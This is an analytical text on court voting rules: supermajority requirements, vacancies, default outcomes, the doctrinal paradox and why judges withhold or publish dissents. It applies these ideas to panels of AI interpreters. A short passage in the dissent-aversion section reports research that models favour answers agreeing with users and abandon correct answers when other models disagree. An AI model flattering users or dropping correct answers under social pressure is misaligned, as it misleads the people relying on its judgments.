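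## Setting the majority required

A court needs a rule for how many members must agree before it can act, whether it counts their first votes or their second. Most courts use a simple majority. Some constitutions require a *supermajority*, a larger share of the votes, before a court can strike down a law.

### Two kinds of error

A court that reviews a law can err by striking it down when it is valid or upholding it when it is invalid. Requiring more votes to strike makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The table shows how often a panel of nine strikes down invalid and valid laws if each member has a competence of 0.7 in both kinds of case. The copying and varying-difficulty models, described earlier, use a correlation of 0.4.

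| Votes needed to strike | Independent: invalid | Independent: valid | Copying: invalid | Copying: valid | Varying difficulty: invalid | Varying difficulty: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 82.1% | 17.9% | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| 6 | 73.0% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 13.5% | 66.3% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 46.3% | 0.4% | 55.8% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 4.0% | under 0.1% | 30.4% | 12.0% | 32.6% | 4.2% |

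With independent errors, going from five votes to six prevents three quarters of the wrongful strikes. With shared errors, it prevents only a quarter of them. In the copying model, all nine members follow a wrong signal in 12 percent of cases, so even unanimity leaves 12 percent of valid laws to fall. Unanimity protects valid laws better in the varying-difficulty model, but the court then upholds two thirds of the invalid ones. (It can also lead members to vote against their own reading.)

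In every model, requiring a sixth vote to strike down a law lets more invalid laws stand. With independent errors, the court upholds 17.2 more of every 100 invalid laws and 7.4 more of every 100 valid ones, a ratio of seven to three. If the two errors are equally bad, the sixth vote is worthwhile only when more than 70 percent of the laws that reach the court are valid. The ratio is the same in the copying model, because a 5–4 split occurs only when nobody copied.

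In the varying-difficulty model the ratio is nearly one to one. A 5–4 split there suggests a hard question, and the majority is right only 53 percent of the time if half the laws are valid. A court with even a mild preference for keeping laws should then require six votes to strike one down. Shared error can therefore make a supermajority less protective while strengthening the case for having one. A tester can see which model better fits a panel of AI interpreters by checking how often 5–4 and 6–3 majorities were right on questions with known answers.

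### The correlation-robust quota

Correlation doesn't always make a panel less likely to strike down an invalid law. An appendix by Kaniovski and Zaigraev extends their pairs-only model to any required number of votes. If *m* of *k* members must be right, the panel's accuracy is

accuracy with independent errors + ½(k − 1) × r × [(m − 1)/(k − 1) − p] × S,

where *r* is the correlation, *p* is competence and *S*, which is always positive, is the rate at which an independent panel's accuracy rises with competence. The correlation has no effect when (m − 1)/(k − 1) equals *p*. The number of votes at which this happens is the *correlation-robust quota*. Below it correlation lowers accuracy, and above it correlation raises accuracy.

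For nine members with a competence of 0.7, the quota is 1 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.6 votes. If the panel needs six votes to strike down a law, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the share of invalid laws it strikes down from 73.0 to 59.2 percent. If it needs seven, the same correlation raises the share from 46.3 to 57.0 percent. Correlated members produce more lopsided votes, which make a high requirement easier to meet.

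Requiring six or seven votes out of nine can make shared error harmless only when the law is invalid, because the formula counts correct votes. The panel strikes down a valid law when at least the required number of members are wrong, and each is wrong with probability 0.3. For that error, correlation has no effect at 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 votes. Every majority rule requires more votes than that, so correlation makes wrongful strikes more common. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 increases their probability from 2.5 to 13.5 percent when six votes are required, and from 0.4 to 3.7 percent when seven are required. The number of votes at which correlation has no effect is the same for valid and invalid laws only if members are right half the time, which would make the panel useless.

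The quota at which correlation stops mattering also depends on the model of correlation. In the copying model, it is the quota at which an independent panel would be exactly as accurate as one member, which is close to six votes for Kohli's nine language models. Kaniovski and Zaigraev's version can't describe a panel as correlated as those nine.

### Supermajority rules in practice

Nebraska's supreme court has seven judges, and five must concur to hold a legislative act unconstitutional under the state constitution (reproduced by Justia). Madgett's *The Five-Judge Rule in Nebraska* (1969) describes how the court had recently upheld a compulsory sterilization act, and juvenile court rules on the burden of proof and jury trial, although most of its judges would have struck them down. In 1970 a state commission recommended abolishing the rule, but Nebraska kept it.

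*The Fifth Judge* recounts *Thompson v. Heineman* (2015), a case about a law on approving oil pipeline routes. Four of the seven judges found the law unconstitutional, but striking it down required five, so it stood. The other three thought that the people who had sued had no right to bring the case and declined to vote on the law itself, so no judge voted to uphold it.

North Dakota's supreme court needs four votes out of five to strike down a law as unconstitutional, according to North Dakota Courts' *Article VI Judicial Branch*. In November 2025, three justices found the state's near-total abortion ban unconstitutionally vague, one vote too few to strike it down. Steurer (2025), in *North Dakota Supreme Court supermajority rule rare among states*, reports that only one other state has such a rule.

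South Korea's Constitutional Court needs six of its nine votes to strike down a law. Article 113 of the constitution sets the same number for removing an impeached official, dissolving a political party and upholding a constitutional complaint, according to Constitute's *Korea (Republic of) 1948 (rev. 1987)*. In 2008 five justices found the criminal ban on adultery unconstitutional, so the ban stood. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Case 20-2(A) KCCR 696* describes an opinion by three justices as the court's. Seven justices struck the ban down in 2015. Prosecutors had indicted about 5,400 more people in the meantime, and the ruling allowed them to seek a retrial, according to PBS's *South Korea strikes down ban on adultery* (2015). If the later reading was right, those indictments are one measure of the harm from falling one vote short in 2008.

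Mexico's 2024 judicial reform replaced a supreme court of eleven justices, eight of whom had to agree to invalidate a law for everyone, with one of nine elected justices, six of whom must agree. That November, seven of the eleven justices supported a challenge to the reform, one fewer than the challenge needed. If the justices vote independently and each is right with probability 0.7, the court would strike down 57.0 percent of invalid laws and 0.4 percent of valid ones under the old rule, and 73.0 and 2.5 percent under the new one. By this calculation the reform made laws easier to strike down, but the calculation doesn't account for the change in who the justices are.

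### Empty seats

South Korea's constitution requires six justices to agree, not two thirds of those sitting, so every vacancy makes the court less likely to act. The table assumes independent members, each with a competence of 0.7.

| Justices sitting | Officials removed who should be | Officials removed who should not be |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 73.0% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 55.2% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 32.9% | 0.4% |
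| 6 | 11.8% | under 0.1% |

Most rows of this table applied to the court at some point in 2024 and 2025. Three seats fell vacant in October 2024, leaving six justices when a statute required seven to hear a case, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. The Asia Business Daily reported that, just before the vacancies began, the court unanimously suspended that statute for seats left empty by expired terms. The six-vote rule still applied.

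In December the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Only six justices were sitting, so any one of them could have kept him in office. *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) describes what followed. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, now acting president, refused to appoint the three justices whom the Assembly had selected, and the Assembly impeached him too. His successor, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of them but withheld the third appointment, even after the court ruled unanimously that this violated the Assembly's authority. Won points out that the officials whose cases were before the court could also shape it by appointing its members.

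The court still had one vacancy when it decided these cases. In January 2025 it split 4–4 on whether to remove the head of the broadcasting regulator, who returned to work after 174 days of suspension (The Asia Business Daily, *Is the Democratic Party Facing an "Impeachment Boomerang"?*). A ninth justice could not have changed that result, because five votes would still have been too few to remove her. In March, before the court had ruled on Yoon, lawyers speculated that it was deadlocked 5–3 (The Asia Business Daily, *Deliberations Continue for Over a Month Amid Reports of Justice Disagreements*). With that split, a ninth justice would have decided whether Yoon stayed in office. The speculation proved wrong, or out of date, in April, when the court voted 8–0 to remove him (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

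A designer could instead require two thirds of the sitting members. With six justices, that means four votes, which would remove 74.4 percent of the officials who should go, about the same as a full court, but also 7.0 percent of those who should stay. The rule would also give a government a reason to keep hostile members off the panel. Filling the vacant seat is a better remedy. Nebraska's constitution, for example, lets its supreme court call retired judges back for temporary duty.

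An AI panel can lose members when a developer withdraws a model or when a model declines to answer. The court should name a replacement for each model in advance and test it as thoroughly as the original. If the court leaves a refusal out of the count, the refusal has the same effect as a vote to uphold the law, as the three abstentions did in Nebraska.

### Deference and minority control

The main argument for a supermajority is deference to elected legislatures. James Bradley Thayer argued in 1893 that a court should strike down a law only if the legislators' mistake is so clear that it is not open to rational question. The legal scholar Evan Caminker has examined supermajority rules as a way to enforce this standard. If four judges out of nine think a law is valid, it's hard for the other five to claim that no reasonable person could.

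A court can easily defer to the legislature twice, though. An opinion by the North Dakota Attorney General cites both a 1935 case holding that a statute must be unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt to be struck down and the rule that four justices must agree. A justice who thinks a law is probably invalid, but is not sure, votes to uphold it under the first standard. Under the second, the law then stands unless four colleagues are sure. With AI interpreters, a designer can avoid this by asking each model only which reading is better and building all the deference into the number of votes required.

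A supermajority requirement also makes the law more stable, because one new appointee is less likely to reverse a result. South Korea's court needs six votes to overrule its own precedents too, which protects its mistakes as much as its good decisions.

Critics object that a supermajority rule lets a minority decide. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* sets out one version of this objection, based on the mathematician Kenneth May's theorem that only majority rule satisfies his four conditions for a fair group decision. A supermajority rule treats all voters alike but fails neutrality, the condition that the result must switch if every voter switches sides. In Korea, for example, a law stands whether five of the nine judges vote against it or for it.

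The theorem doesn't settle the question for people who believe that striking down a valid law is the worse error, because they want the rule to treat the two results differently. The stronger objection to a supermajority is that it may be a poor way to act on that belief. Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated juries that deliberate, using a measure of value that allowed for one error being worse than the other, and still concluded that a jury should not need more than a simple majority. Their simulated jurors decided criminal guilt, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to real judges who disagree about a constitution.

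### What happens without enough votes

Every voting rule needs a *default*, the result that takes effect if too few members vote to change it. Suppose five of nine judges think a law is invalid. The law stands if six votes are needed to strike it down, but falls if six are needed to uphold it.

Changing the default outcome can matter more than changing the number of votes required. With independent members of competence 0.7, requiring six votes instead of five to strike down a law reduces the share of valid laws struck down from 9.9 to 2.5 percent. If a law instead needs six votes to survive, the court strikes down 27.0 percent of valid laws and 97.5 percent of invalid ones.

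Ohio once used both defaults, and the lower court in effect chose between them. From 1912 to 1968 its constitution required all but one of the supreme court's judges to agree before the court could strike down a law. If the court of appeals had already held the law invalid, however, a simple majority could affirm. Four of the seven judges could therefore strike down a law that the court of appeals had held invalid, but not one it had upheld.

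Delaying a ruling can have a different result from voting and falling short of the required majority. South Korea's constitution suspends an impeached official until the court rules. The official returns to office if fewer than six justices vote for removal, but stays suspended as long as the court doesn't rule. Someone who wants the official gone but can't find six votes therefore gains by delaying the ruling.

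Many questions about a founding text have no natural default answer for when the panel falls short of the required majority. If a charter is unclear about whether a president may serve a third term, the panel could need six votes to allow it or six to forbid it. An operator who writes the question for a panel of language models could choose between these rules without anyone noticing. The charter should therefore name the default for each kind of question, such as the reading that limits the officeholder.

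The panel could also require six votes for either answer and send all other cases to a larger human court. With independent errors, it would decide 73.0 percent of cases correctly and 2.5 percent wrongly, and refer the other 24.5 percent. In the copying model, it would refer only 14.7 percent and decide 13.5 percent wrongly. Shared errors produce more wrong rulings and fewer referrals, so a low referral rate is not evidence that the panel is doing well.

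### Voting on the result or on each issue

Even a simple majority can give two opposite results. Suppose the street vendor's ordinance is void only if the free-speech guarantee covers newspaper sales on the sidewalk *and* the ban goes further than the city needs.

| Judge | Does the guarantee cover the sales? | Does the ban go too far? | Vote on the ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Void |
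| B | Yes | No | Valid |
| C | No | Yes | Valid |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Valid** |

The city wins 2–1 if the judges vote on the result, but the vendor wins if they vote on each issue and apply the legal rule to the answers. Kornhauser and Sager called this problem the *doctrinal paradox*.

To compare the accuracy of the two methods, suppose each member is right about each issue 70 percent of the time, independently of the other issue and the other members. In the second row below, the ordinance is valid because one of the two conditions fails.

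| | Three members: result | Three members: issues | Nine members: result | Nine members: issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void ordinances struck down | 48.5% | 61.5% | 47.5% | 81.2% |
| Valid ordinances struck down | 11.4% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 8.9% |

A member votes "void" on a void ordinance only if she is right about both issues, which happens 49 percent of the time. Her competence on the result is therefore below one half, so a larger panel does slightly worse. Voting on each issue keeps competence at 0.7, so a larger panel helps. When voiding an ordinance requires both findings, voting on the result works like a hidden supermajority requirement for voiding it. The bias reverses if either of two defects is enough to void the ordinance. Two judges who each find a different defect then outvote a third who finds none, even though no majority finds either defect.

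The South Korean ruling on Han's impeachment in March 2025 shows how a court can report its votes on each issue as well as on the outcome. Han argued that impeaching an acting president required 200 votes in the Assembly, and the motion had received 192. Six of the eight justices held that 151 were enough (The Korea Times, 2025). The other two would have dismissed the case because the motion fell short of 200. Of the six, five rejected the motion on its merits and one voted to remove him. Four of those five found that he had violated the constitution, but not gravely enough for removal (JURIST, *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president*, 2025). Counting votes by issue or by outcome led to the same result, since only one justice thought his conduct justified removal. But a seven-to-one vote alone would not have shown the finding that he had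 violated the constitution.

The outcome of the Nebraska pipeline case also depended on this choice. The three judges who thought that nobody had a right to sue lost that issue 4–3. If the court had then required them to accept the majority's answer and vote on the law itself, one more vote against it would have struck it down.

Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges could vote in each case on which method to use, but by then the judges can see who wins under each method. An AI panel can fix the method beforehand, because software can put each issue to every model separately and combine the answers by a published rule. The software can also have the models vote on the result, and refer the case to a human court if that vote conflicts with the combined answers. Someone still has to divide the case into issues, and a different division can change the winner, so the court should let both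 sides comment on the list of issues before the models see it.

### Counting votes on a mixed panel

Nobody seems to have tested different vote requirements on panels of AI interpreters. But the arithmetic suggests that which members agree can matter more than how many do. Suppose a panel has six language models and three human judges, each right 70 percent of the time. The models always agree with one another, and the judges' errors are independent of the models' and of one another's.

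Under a six-vote rule, the models alone decide every case, and they strike down 30 percent of valid laws. If striking down a law instead requires a majority of the models and a majority of the judges, the panel strikes down only 0.3 × 0.216, or 6.5 percent, of valid laws. But it also strikes down fewer invalid ones, 54.9 percent instead of 70 percent.

The gain would be smaller with real models, because they don't always agree and they share some mistakes with judges who learned from the same law books. It would disappear if the judges saw the models' votes first and followed them.

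## Why judges hold back dissents

The voting rules discussed so far count recorded votes, but a judge who disagrees with her colleagues may vote with them anyway. In 2008 Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, named this reluctance to disagree publicly *dissent aversion*. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner 2011) models it and tests the model on US federal courts.

### What a dissent costs

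Appeals judges must write the majority opinions assigned to them, but dissents are optional. In the model, a judge who disagrees writes a dissent only if she expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. A dissent may influence the law or improve her reputation, and she may enjoy saying what she thinks. But it takes time to write and loses her some goodwill. The judge who wrote the majority opinion has to revise it to answer her, may resent the criticism, and may be less willing to join her opinions in later cases.

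Dissents should therefore be rarer on courts with heavy caseloads, where judges have less time. They should also be rarer on courts with few judges, because the same judges sit together often and have more reason to stay on good terms. They should be more common where judges are further apart ideologically, because those judges have more to disagree about.

Suppose a court has five Republican and seven Democratic appointees. About 80 percent of randomly drawn three-judge panels will include appointees of both parties. If one judge disagrees with the other two in 40 percent of the cases these mixed panels hear, there is a disagreement in about 32 of every 100 cases. If judges dissent in only a quarter of those 32 cases, the public sees eight dissents and 92 decisions that look unanimous, even though the judges disagreed in 24 of the 92.

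Dissent aversion also makes individual voting records misleading. Suppose Democratic appointees favor the conservative side in 30 percent of cases and Republican appointees favor it in 70 percent. A Democratic appointee who serves with one other Democratic appointee and ten Republican ones will sit with two Republican appointees on 82 percent of her panels. If she dissents in a quarter of the cases where she disagrees with them, she will vote for the conservative side 54.5 percent of the time. On a court with three Republican appointees and nine Democratic ones, a Republican appointee who dissents at the same rate will vote for the conservative side 50.3 percent of the time, so he will look more liberal than she does.

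### Testing the model

| | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a dissent | 62% | 2.6% of those decided on the merits; 7.8% of published opinions |
| Majority opinions per judge per year | 8 to 10 | 54 |
| Average majority opinion, no dissent | 3,362 words | 3,354 words |
| Average majority opinion, one dissent | 4,006 words | 4,733 words |
| Later citations to the majority opinion, same court | 7.8 | 13.2 |
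| Later citations to the dissent, same court | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The 62 percent covers all Supreme Court cases from 1952 to 2008. The figures on length and citations come from three of the court's terms and from 1,025 published appellate opinions, only 80 of which drew a dissent. (*The Behavior of Federal Judges* later added another 422 appellate dissents from a second database.)

Part of the gap between the courts arises because nine judges are more likely to disagree than three. If each judge independently favors the appellant with probability *p*, a panel of *n* judges disagrees with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.7, that is 63 percent for three judges and 96 percent for nine. Epstein and colleagues multiply this probability by a fixed willingness to dissent and conclude that panel size can roughly double the dissent rate. But the Supreme Court's rate is at least seven times that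 of the three-judge panels.

They understate the effect of size, because up to four judges on a court of nine may disagree with the majority, and each can decide to dissent. If each disagreeing judge dissents a quarter of the time, 16 percent of cases on the court of three and 49 percent on the court of nine will have a dissent, which is still only a threefold difference. Some of the rest of the gap in dissent rates must come from the Supreme Court's habit of choosing hard cases, rather than from a difference in dissent aversion.

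Dissents seem to make work for the majority. In Epstein and colleagues' data, appellate majority opinions were 41 percent longer when there was a dissent, though they give a figure of about 20 percent in their introduction. The difference was still nearly 1,400 words after they adjusted for the type of case and whether the panel reversed the lower court. But a hard case can produce both a long opinion and a dissent, and these adjustments don't capture difficulty well.

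Dissenters gain very little influence, at least as measured by citations. Later opinions from the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 appellate dissents. A dissent may do more to attract the Supreme Court's attention. The Court agreed to hear 9.0 percent of appeals in which a judge had dissented below, compared with 1.7 percent of the others, though dissents may also just be more common in important cases.

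A comparison of the 12 regional circuits from 1990 to 2006 supported all three predictions. Having 10 percent more judges was associated with a dissent rate about 6.5 percent higher, while having 10 percent more cases per judge was associated with a rate about 7 percent lower. Judges also dissented more in circuits with a wider ideological spread.

The split of the Fifth Circuit supports the claim about workload but offers little support for the claim about goodwill. When Congress divided the court in the early 1980s, it went from 25 judges to 13, and its dissent rate fell from an average of 3.6 percent before the split to 1.7 percent after it. The goodwill argument predicts a fall like this. But ten of the 25 judges had arrived only in 1980, so the court had about 15 judges for most of the earlier period. Caseloads had also risen sharply, and once Epstein and colleagues accounted for caseload,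 the number of judges made no significant difference.

The Supreme Court is also hard to explain with the goodwill argument. Its justices sit together in every case, so they have the most to lose by annoying one another, yet they dissent far more often. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a dissent irritates other judges less when they have time to answer it, and that a dissenter on a court of nine often has allies. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't test the goodwill argument.

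Better evidence for goodwill comes from *The Elevator Effect*, a 2023 book by Morgan Hazelton, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson. According to ABA Journal's *What's on the Shelf?*, sharing an elevator can be uncomfortable after one judge has called the other's opinion "plainly wrong". *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals* (Larsen and Devins, 2026) cites the book's finding that concern for collegiality can weaken the link between ideological disagreement and writing separately.

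### Giving way without being persuaded

Dissent aversion can also explain some panel effects, in which a judge votes differently because of who sits with her. Suppose a lone judge would gain five units of satisfaction from winning a case and lose two by writing a dissent. Her two colleagues prefer the other result, but each would gain only one unit from winning and lose one and a half by answering her dissent. They give way, and the panel rules 3–0 for her side even though nobody has changed their mind.

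The result depends on how much a dissent burdens the *majority*. If it didn't burden them at all, they would never give way to prevent one. Dissent aversion would then keep judges who disagreed only mildly from dissenting, but it wouldn't change who won.

Fischman (2007), in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, estimated the burden a dissent places on the dissenter and on the majority, using 1,892 asylum cases from the Ninth Circuit and 977 sex-discrimination cases from other circuits. In the asylum cases, dissents burdened both sides. The judges decided 95 percent of these cases unanimously, but he estimates that they agreed at the outset in about 49 percent. When they compromised, the minority's view won about a third of the time. In the sex-discrimination cases, the judges were unanimous 93 percent of the time and agreed at the outset in an estimated 57 percent. There the burden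 on the majority was not clearly above zero, so the threat of a dissent may have had little effect on who won.

Fischman inferred the judges' initial views from how each judge voted across many cases and panels, rather than observing them directly. His model also does not account for persuasion, so it counts a judge who was convinced by a colleague as having compromised.

Researchers should be able to tell a judge who changed her mind from one who merely went along. The first should keep her new view when she hears a similar case on a different panel, while the second should return to her old view. Random assignment makes this comparison feasible. When judges are busy, they should also go along more often and change their minds less often, because persuasion takes time.

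The evidence so far fits both accounts. In *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, Beim and Kastellec found that ideological diversity on a panel, and the potential for dissent that comes with it, played a significant role in decisions in death-penalty appeals. But a diverse panel also hears a wider range of arguments. At the Supreme Court, Justice Byron White switched to the majority in 22.5 percent of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, and to the minority in 3.3 percent of the cases in which he had first voted with the majority. A judge who disliked dissenting would behave like this, but so would an open-minded one, since more of his colleagues would be arguing for the majority's side.

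### Better reasons for restraint

Larsen and Devins interviewed more than 25 judges, who gave a kinder account. They said they regularly changed their minds after talking to colleagues or reading drafts. In some circuits, two judges who already have the votes will ask the third whether a narrower ruling would let her join. If she accepts, the public record shows no dissent, even though her disagreement limited the ruling. Edwards, in *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making*, objects that statistical studies don't properly evaluate this moderating effect. Interviews have a different weakness, because few judges would tell a researcher that they were too busy to object.

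Both friendship and hostility among judges can encourage dissent. In the interviews, judges said they were more willing to dissent when they knew they would remain friends afterwards. But Edwards recalls that on his own court in the 1980s, judges dissented more when they distrusted one another. The Sixth Circuit, which had the highest dissent rate in the 12-circuit comparison, was notorious for bad relations during part of that period. Hostility can leave judges with no goodwill to lose by dissenting.

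A judge may also hold back a dissent because she regards the question as settled. After losing the argument in one case, she may apply the majority's rule in the next so that litigants know what the law is. She does this out of respect for precedent, even though her own reading hasn't changed.

Other judges like dissenting. Epstein and colleagues allow for this in their model, and Larsen and Devins describe appeals judges who seem to write for a national audience, perhaps hoping for a Supreme Court seat. One judge accompanied his dissent with an 18-minute video in which he showed how to take guns apart. A dissent therefore doesn't always mean that the case was close.

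### What a unanimous decision hides

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg acknowledged that she sometimes didn't dissent in cases she thought less important, such as tax disputes, and saved her dissents for subjects like gender equality. Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* calls some of the resulting unanimity "faux agreement".

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012), in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, argue that when little is at stake, even a slight reluctance to dissent will produce unanimity. About 30 percent of the Supreme Court's argued cases from 1946 to 2009 were decided unanimously. A dissent in the lower court, which suggests higher stakes, made unanimity about 7 percentage points less likely.

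Unanimous decisions also followed the court's politics, though weakly. On average, 41 percent of them were conservative. The estimates imply that replacing a court of eight Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee with a court of eight Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee would lower this share by 11 to 19 percentage points. So a 9–0 vote doesn't show that the law left the justices no choice or that anyone suppressed a dissent, because justices with similar politics can sincerely agree.

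Private records from older courts provide direct evidence that judges suppressed disagreement. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used the docket books in which Chief Justice Morrison Waite recorded conference votes between 1874 and 1888. They found systematic evidence that justices who had disagreed in private appeared united in public. Cushman, in *Inside the Taft Court*, used similar records from the 1920s to check which unanimous decisions had also been unanimous in conference. Cushman also found that three justices, including Oliver Wendell Holmes, were less favorable to civil rights and liberties in conference than their published positions suggest.

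Professional ethics encouraged judges to hold back dissents. The Hoover Institution quotes a 1924 canon that told judges on the highest courts to use "effort and self-restraint to promote solidarity of conclusion". Sunstein (2014), in *Unanimity and Disagreement on the Supreme Court*, dates the end of the custom to 1941, when the court, which had issued very few separate opinions, abruptly began issuing more. Harlan Fiske Stone, the lone dissenter in the 1940 flag-salute case, became chief justice that year. Walker, Epstein and Dixon (1988), in *On the Mysterious Demise of Consensual Norms*, describe the change as radical and apparently permanent. New justices were also joining the court, but such a sudden and lasting change probably had more to do with what justices thought proper to publish than with how often they disagreed.

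A low dissent rate is therefore weak evidence that judges agree. Someone comparing two courts needs to know how busy each court is, whether its figures include unpublished decisions, and what its customs on dissent are. A court's rate may fall just because its judges have more cases.

### What an AI interpreter has to lose

Most of these reasons to hold back a dissent don't apply to language models on a panel. A model can write a dissent in seconds for very little money, and if it starts each case afresh, it has no friendships to protect. But it also has no career to advance by dissenting, so a designer shouldn't expect it to write a dissent unless the prompt asks for one.

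Training may still push models towards agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people rating chatbot answers sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one, and developers use such ratings in post-training. That study concerned agreement with users, but models also often abandon correct answers when other models disagree.

The court could also add pressure against dissent if its operator replaces models that dissent often or retrains them on majority decisions. The panel would then be made up of models that tend to agree, and it would behave as if it had dissent aversion, even if nobody intended that.

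A tester can directly measure a model's willingness to dissent, which Epstein and colleagues had to infer for judges. Each model first casts a sealed vote on the same 100 cases. The tester then shows it the majority's draft opinion and asks it to join or dissent. If a model was in the minority in 30 cases and dissents in 12 of them, its willingness to dissent is 0.4. To find out whether the draft's arguments persuaded it in the other 18, the tester can repeat the second step with drafts that state the result without reasons. If the model joins just as often, the arguments made no difference.

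### Getting disagreement onto the record

Evidence from the circuits suggests that giving judges fewer cases is the most reliable way to get more dissents. It is also expensive, so a court may want to make dissenting easier in other ways.

A court could publish dissents anonymously. This would protect a judge from public anger but hardly from her colleagues, since on a panel of three the other two members would know who wrote the dissent. An unsigned dissent also takes as long to write as a signed one. Anonymity may be more useful for discouraging judges from dissenting for attention.

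A court could instead require every judge to write separately in every case, as English judges traditionally did. Nobody would then take a separate opinion as an affront. But an appeals judge who now writes 54 opinions a year would have to write about 160, and lawyers would have to work out the ruling from three opinions. Software can easily collect separate opinions from AI interpreters, though someone still has to read them.

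Another option is to assign one member to argue against the majority, which gives colleagues no reason to resent her. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that this works less well than real disagreement. In a 2001 study with Keith Brown and John Rogers, groups produced more and better ideas when a member genuinely disagreed than when someone openly played devil's advocate. Nemeth also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further support for the view they already held. An assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice. None of this work tested judges on a real court.

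Assigned dissents also cannot serve as a warning. If every case has one, a rule like the Third Circuit's, which treats a dissent as a vote for rehearing, would apply to every case. The court should label an assigned dissent as such and leave it out of the vote. It should do the same with dissents from a language model prompted to disagree.

An easier method is to ask each judge, after the decision, whether she would have reached the same result sitting alone. She could answer yes or no on a confidential form, which takes a minute and gives her colleagues nothing to rebut. The full court could then review a sample of the unanimous decisions in which a judge answered no. A judge whose colleagues changed her mind might also answer no, so the form should ask separately whether she now thinks the decision is right.

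## Publishing dissents and preserving rival readings

When a court publishes a dissenting judge's reasons, which some courts forbid, it keeps a *rival reading* available, meaning an interpretation that lost the vote but remains arguable. A lawyer who wants to reopen the question ten years later needs those reasons. Judges can use a confidential form to tell the court that they disagreed, but the form is no use to her.

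### Who may publish a dissent

Raffaelli (2012), in *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, says the British custom of every judge giving a separate opinion comes from the House of Lords, whose members could speak as freely on an appeal as on other business. The UK Supreme Court, which took over these appeals in 2009, kept the custom but has issued single judgments more often. The US Supreme Court, Germany's constitutional court and the European Court of Human Rights issue one opinion for the court, and judges who disagree may attach signed opinions.

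The Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on EU law, issues a single judgment with no vote count and no dissents. France's supreme administrative court has held that a court may not even call a decision unanimous, because that would reveal how each judge voted. In Italy, a judge can have her dissent recorded, but the record stays in a sealed envelope. If someone other than the judge assigned to a constitutional case drafts the decision, Italian lawyers infer that the assigned judge disagreed with it.

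Raffaelli found that 20 of the 27 EU member states let at least some judges publish separate opinions. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* lists Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Malta as the ones that still prohibit them. In 2012 Ireland had the oddest rule, which allowed dissents in ordinary cases but not in constitutional ones. (Irish voters removed most of that ban in 2013.)

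### Why Germany admitted dissents

German courts kept their votes secret for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A nineteenth-century commission argued that law develops through "careful reflection in libraries", not polemical dissents, according to *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts* (Kelemen, 2013). When Germany created its constitutional court after the Second World War, lawmakers rejected a proposal to let judges publish dissents.

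The court soon found secrecy inconvenient. In an early dispute connected with a treaty for a European army, it tried to stop rumors of a close vote by announcing that the judges had voted 20 to 2. In 1966 it split 4–4 over a police search of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. With no majority to supply the court's reasons, the judgment set out the views of both groups. The same thing happened in another case in 1969. In 1970 parliament gave the judges a right to publish separate opinions, which largely formalized what the court was already doing.

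The judges used the new right immediately. On 15 December 1970 the court upheld, by five votes to three, a constitutional amendment that allowed surveillance without telling the person concerned. The majority saved the amendment by reading it as still requiring notice afterwards in some cases. In their dissent, Judges Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) replied that the wording was too clear to allow that reading. They thought the amendment was void because it violated the clause that protects the constitution's basic principles from amendment.

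In the first year, judges wrote 17 separate opinions in 72 judgments. By 2012 only about 6 percent of decisions had one, and Raffaelli reports that the judges still tried hard to agree. But a decision without a published dissent wasn't necessarily unanimous. Mayer's *A Parallel Legal Universe* (2025) examined 35 of the court's decisions on European integration and found a clear statement of unanimity in only five. Others recorded a split vote even though no judge had published a dissent.

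### Three dissents that outlived the majority

A useful dissent states a rule that could replace the majority's, answers the majority's arguments and gives later litigants a text to cite. Three American dissents are famous because later courts adopted their positions, though none of those courts simply copied the dissenter's reasoning.

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld by seven votes to one a Louisiana law requiring separate railway cars for black and white passengers. The majority said that if black people saw the law as a badge of inferiority, that was their own interpretation. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that everyone knew its purpose was to keep black passengers away from white ones. He argued that the Constitution is "color-blind". Constance Baker Motley, who worked with Thurgood Marshall on the school segregation cases, recalled that Marshall read the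 dissent aloud when he was discouraged. In 1954 the Court held unanimously in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but its opinion relied on the harm to black children and did not adopt Harlan's color-blind rule. In the 2023 university admissions case, the majority quoted Harlan against affirmative action, and the dissenters accused it of misreading him.

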